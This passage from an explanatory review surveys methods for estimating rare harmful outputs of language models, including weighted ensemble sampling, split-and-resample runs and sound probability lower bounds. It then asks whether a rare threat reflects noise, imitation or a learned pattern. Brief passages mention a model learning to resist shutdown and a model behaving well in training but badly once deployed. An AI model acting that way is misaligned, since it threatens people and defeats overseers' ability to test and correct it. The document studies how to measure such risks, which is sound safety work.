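*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (September 2026) uses the same chain of steps without access to the model's activations. It collects prompt-reply pairs at increasing levels of severity and multiplies the probabilities of the steps. The pairs also show what the behaviour looks like as it becomes more severe.

### Moving effort towards promising replies

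In *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026) estimate how often a small story-writing model produces a rare kind of reply to a fixed prompt. They repeatedly cut a story at a random point, let the model write a new ending, and accept or reject the change according to how unusual the result is. They do this in several runs, each with a different preference for unusual text, then reweight and combine the results. Their examples are stories that are very hard to read or have very low probability, both of which a program can measure without a fallible judge.

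*Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, October 2026) adapts a method from physics that leaves the model's probabilities unchanged. The method tracks many partial replies at once, each with a weight. The model extends every reply by a few tokens, and a program then groups the replies by how likely they seem to end in the unwanted behaviour. The program copies replies in the groups that seem more likely to end that way and drops some from the others, but keeps each group's total weight the same.

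With 100 partial replies, each starts with a weight of 0.01. Suppose two of them, with a total weight of 0.02, look likely to become harmful. The program might replace those two with 50 copies, each with a weight of 0.0004, and cut the other 98 to 50. If five of the copies end up harmful and none of the other replies do, the estimate is 5 × 0.0004, or 0.2%. Bad grouping wastes computation but doesn't bias the estimate, because every token still comes from the original model and the weights account for the copying.

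Whether the method is worth using depends on how replies are grouped. A judge of harm has little evidence when a reply is only a few words long, so Liu and colleagues group replies by the model's activations at first and by the judge's score later. They tested this on a prompt that leads a small model to write a toxic story about 12 times in a million. Over 40 runs of 14,336 samples each, the best version's estimates averaged 12.9 in a million, and about 3% of runs gave an estimate of zero. Ordinary sampling would give zero in about 84% of runs of that size.

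Individual runs were still unreliable, with a standard deviation between runs of 20 in a million, larger than the probability itself. Ordinary sampling with the same budget would have a standard deviation of about 29 in a million, so the method needed about half as many samples for the same precision. Grouping by the judge's score alone did worse than ordinary sampling, and random grouping did worse still. Liu and colleagues also rank the methods by how close their averages came to a reference value, but that value comes from 13 toxic stories in about a million samples and could easily be off by a quarter.

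The gains were uneven on a larger model too. For two harmful requests to Llama 3.1 8B, where the behaviour had probabilities of 2.6% and 3.8%, the estimates varied between runs at least as much as estimates from ordinary sampling would. For a third, where the probability was 0.25%, they varied less than half as much as ordinary sampling estimates would. There were only five runs of each, but it makes sense that the method helps most when the behaviour is rarest.

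The method's advantage is clearest when the definition of harm changes. After sampling, Liu and colleagues lowered the threshold for counting a story as toxic, which raised the true probability of a toxic story from 44 to 289 in a million. Several versions of their method estimated the new probability to within about 2% using the old samples. Two methods whose sampling had targeted the original definition gave estimates about 60% too low, because they had undersampled the stories that only now counted as toxic, much like reply Z in the example.

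None of these estimates comes with a guarantee. In *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026) calculate a guaranteed lower limit on the probability of a harmful reply. They treat all possible replies as a tree that branches at every token, search the branches that seem most likely to turn harmful, and add up the probabilities of the harmful ones they find. If the search finds two separate harmful branches with probabilities of three in 10 million and one in 10 million, the total probability of a harmful reply is at least four in 10 million. If the search misses some harmful branches, the limit is still correct but further below the true probability.

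The guarantee holds only if the judge is right and a reply that becomes harmful stays harmful whatever follows. It can prove a lower limit on a model's risk, but an upper limit still depends on something like the 3/n rule.

### Whether a rare output reveals the model's character

Kaur points out that a harm rate depends on the model but also changes with the way testers prompt it, the scoring rule, the kind of threat and the sampling settings, while the model stays the same. Even a perfectly estimated figure such as "one threat per million replies" therefore describes what the model produces in a particular set-up, not how hostile the model is.

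Training should also be expected to leave some probability of bad behaviour. Dorman and colleagues note that newly trained models often produce undesirable text and that post-training pushes it into the tail of the distribution. Under the formula for the optimum of reward training, a penalised reply becomes rare but never impossible. Finding one such reply in a billion samples is therefore consistent with a model that has no hidden tendency.

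A threat in a model's reply might be sampling noise. A threat with a probability of one in a million could consist of one very unlikely token followed by words that are each nearly certain. The fluent continuation shows that the model has learned how threats are worded, as expected of a model trained on novels and news, but it is weak evidence that the model tends to start them.

The threat might also be imitation. If a prompt reads like the opening of a thriller, the model may write a menacing reply because it fits the genre. Or the threat might come from a broader learned pattern, such as a habit of resisting shutdown that training happened to reward. These explanations overlap, since imitation is learned too, but a broader pattern would affect the model's behaviour in more contexts.

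Testers can check this by varying the context, as with the record labels. A single probability, however precise, can't show whether a threat is noise, imitation or a learned pattern. If the same threat turns up equally often after requests for recipes and tax advice, it is probably noise. If it appears only when the prompt contains a menacing character, imitation is the simpler explanation. A learned pattern should persist when the wording and setting change, and should produce different actions that serve the same end.

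Wu and Hilton discuss the hardest case, a model that behaves well when it seems to be in training and badly once deployed. They suggest estimating the probability of catastrophe over a range of inputs wide enough to include any the model might receive in deployment. Catastrophe would have to be defined so strictly that no model could meet the definition by accident, because otherwise ordinary noise would make every model look dangerous.

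The cause of a rare output helps predict whether it will stay rare. A reply that results from noise should stay about as rare when people use the model for something new. But a reply that depends on a particular context could become common if many users supply that context, even if the original estimate was correct.
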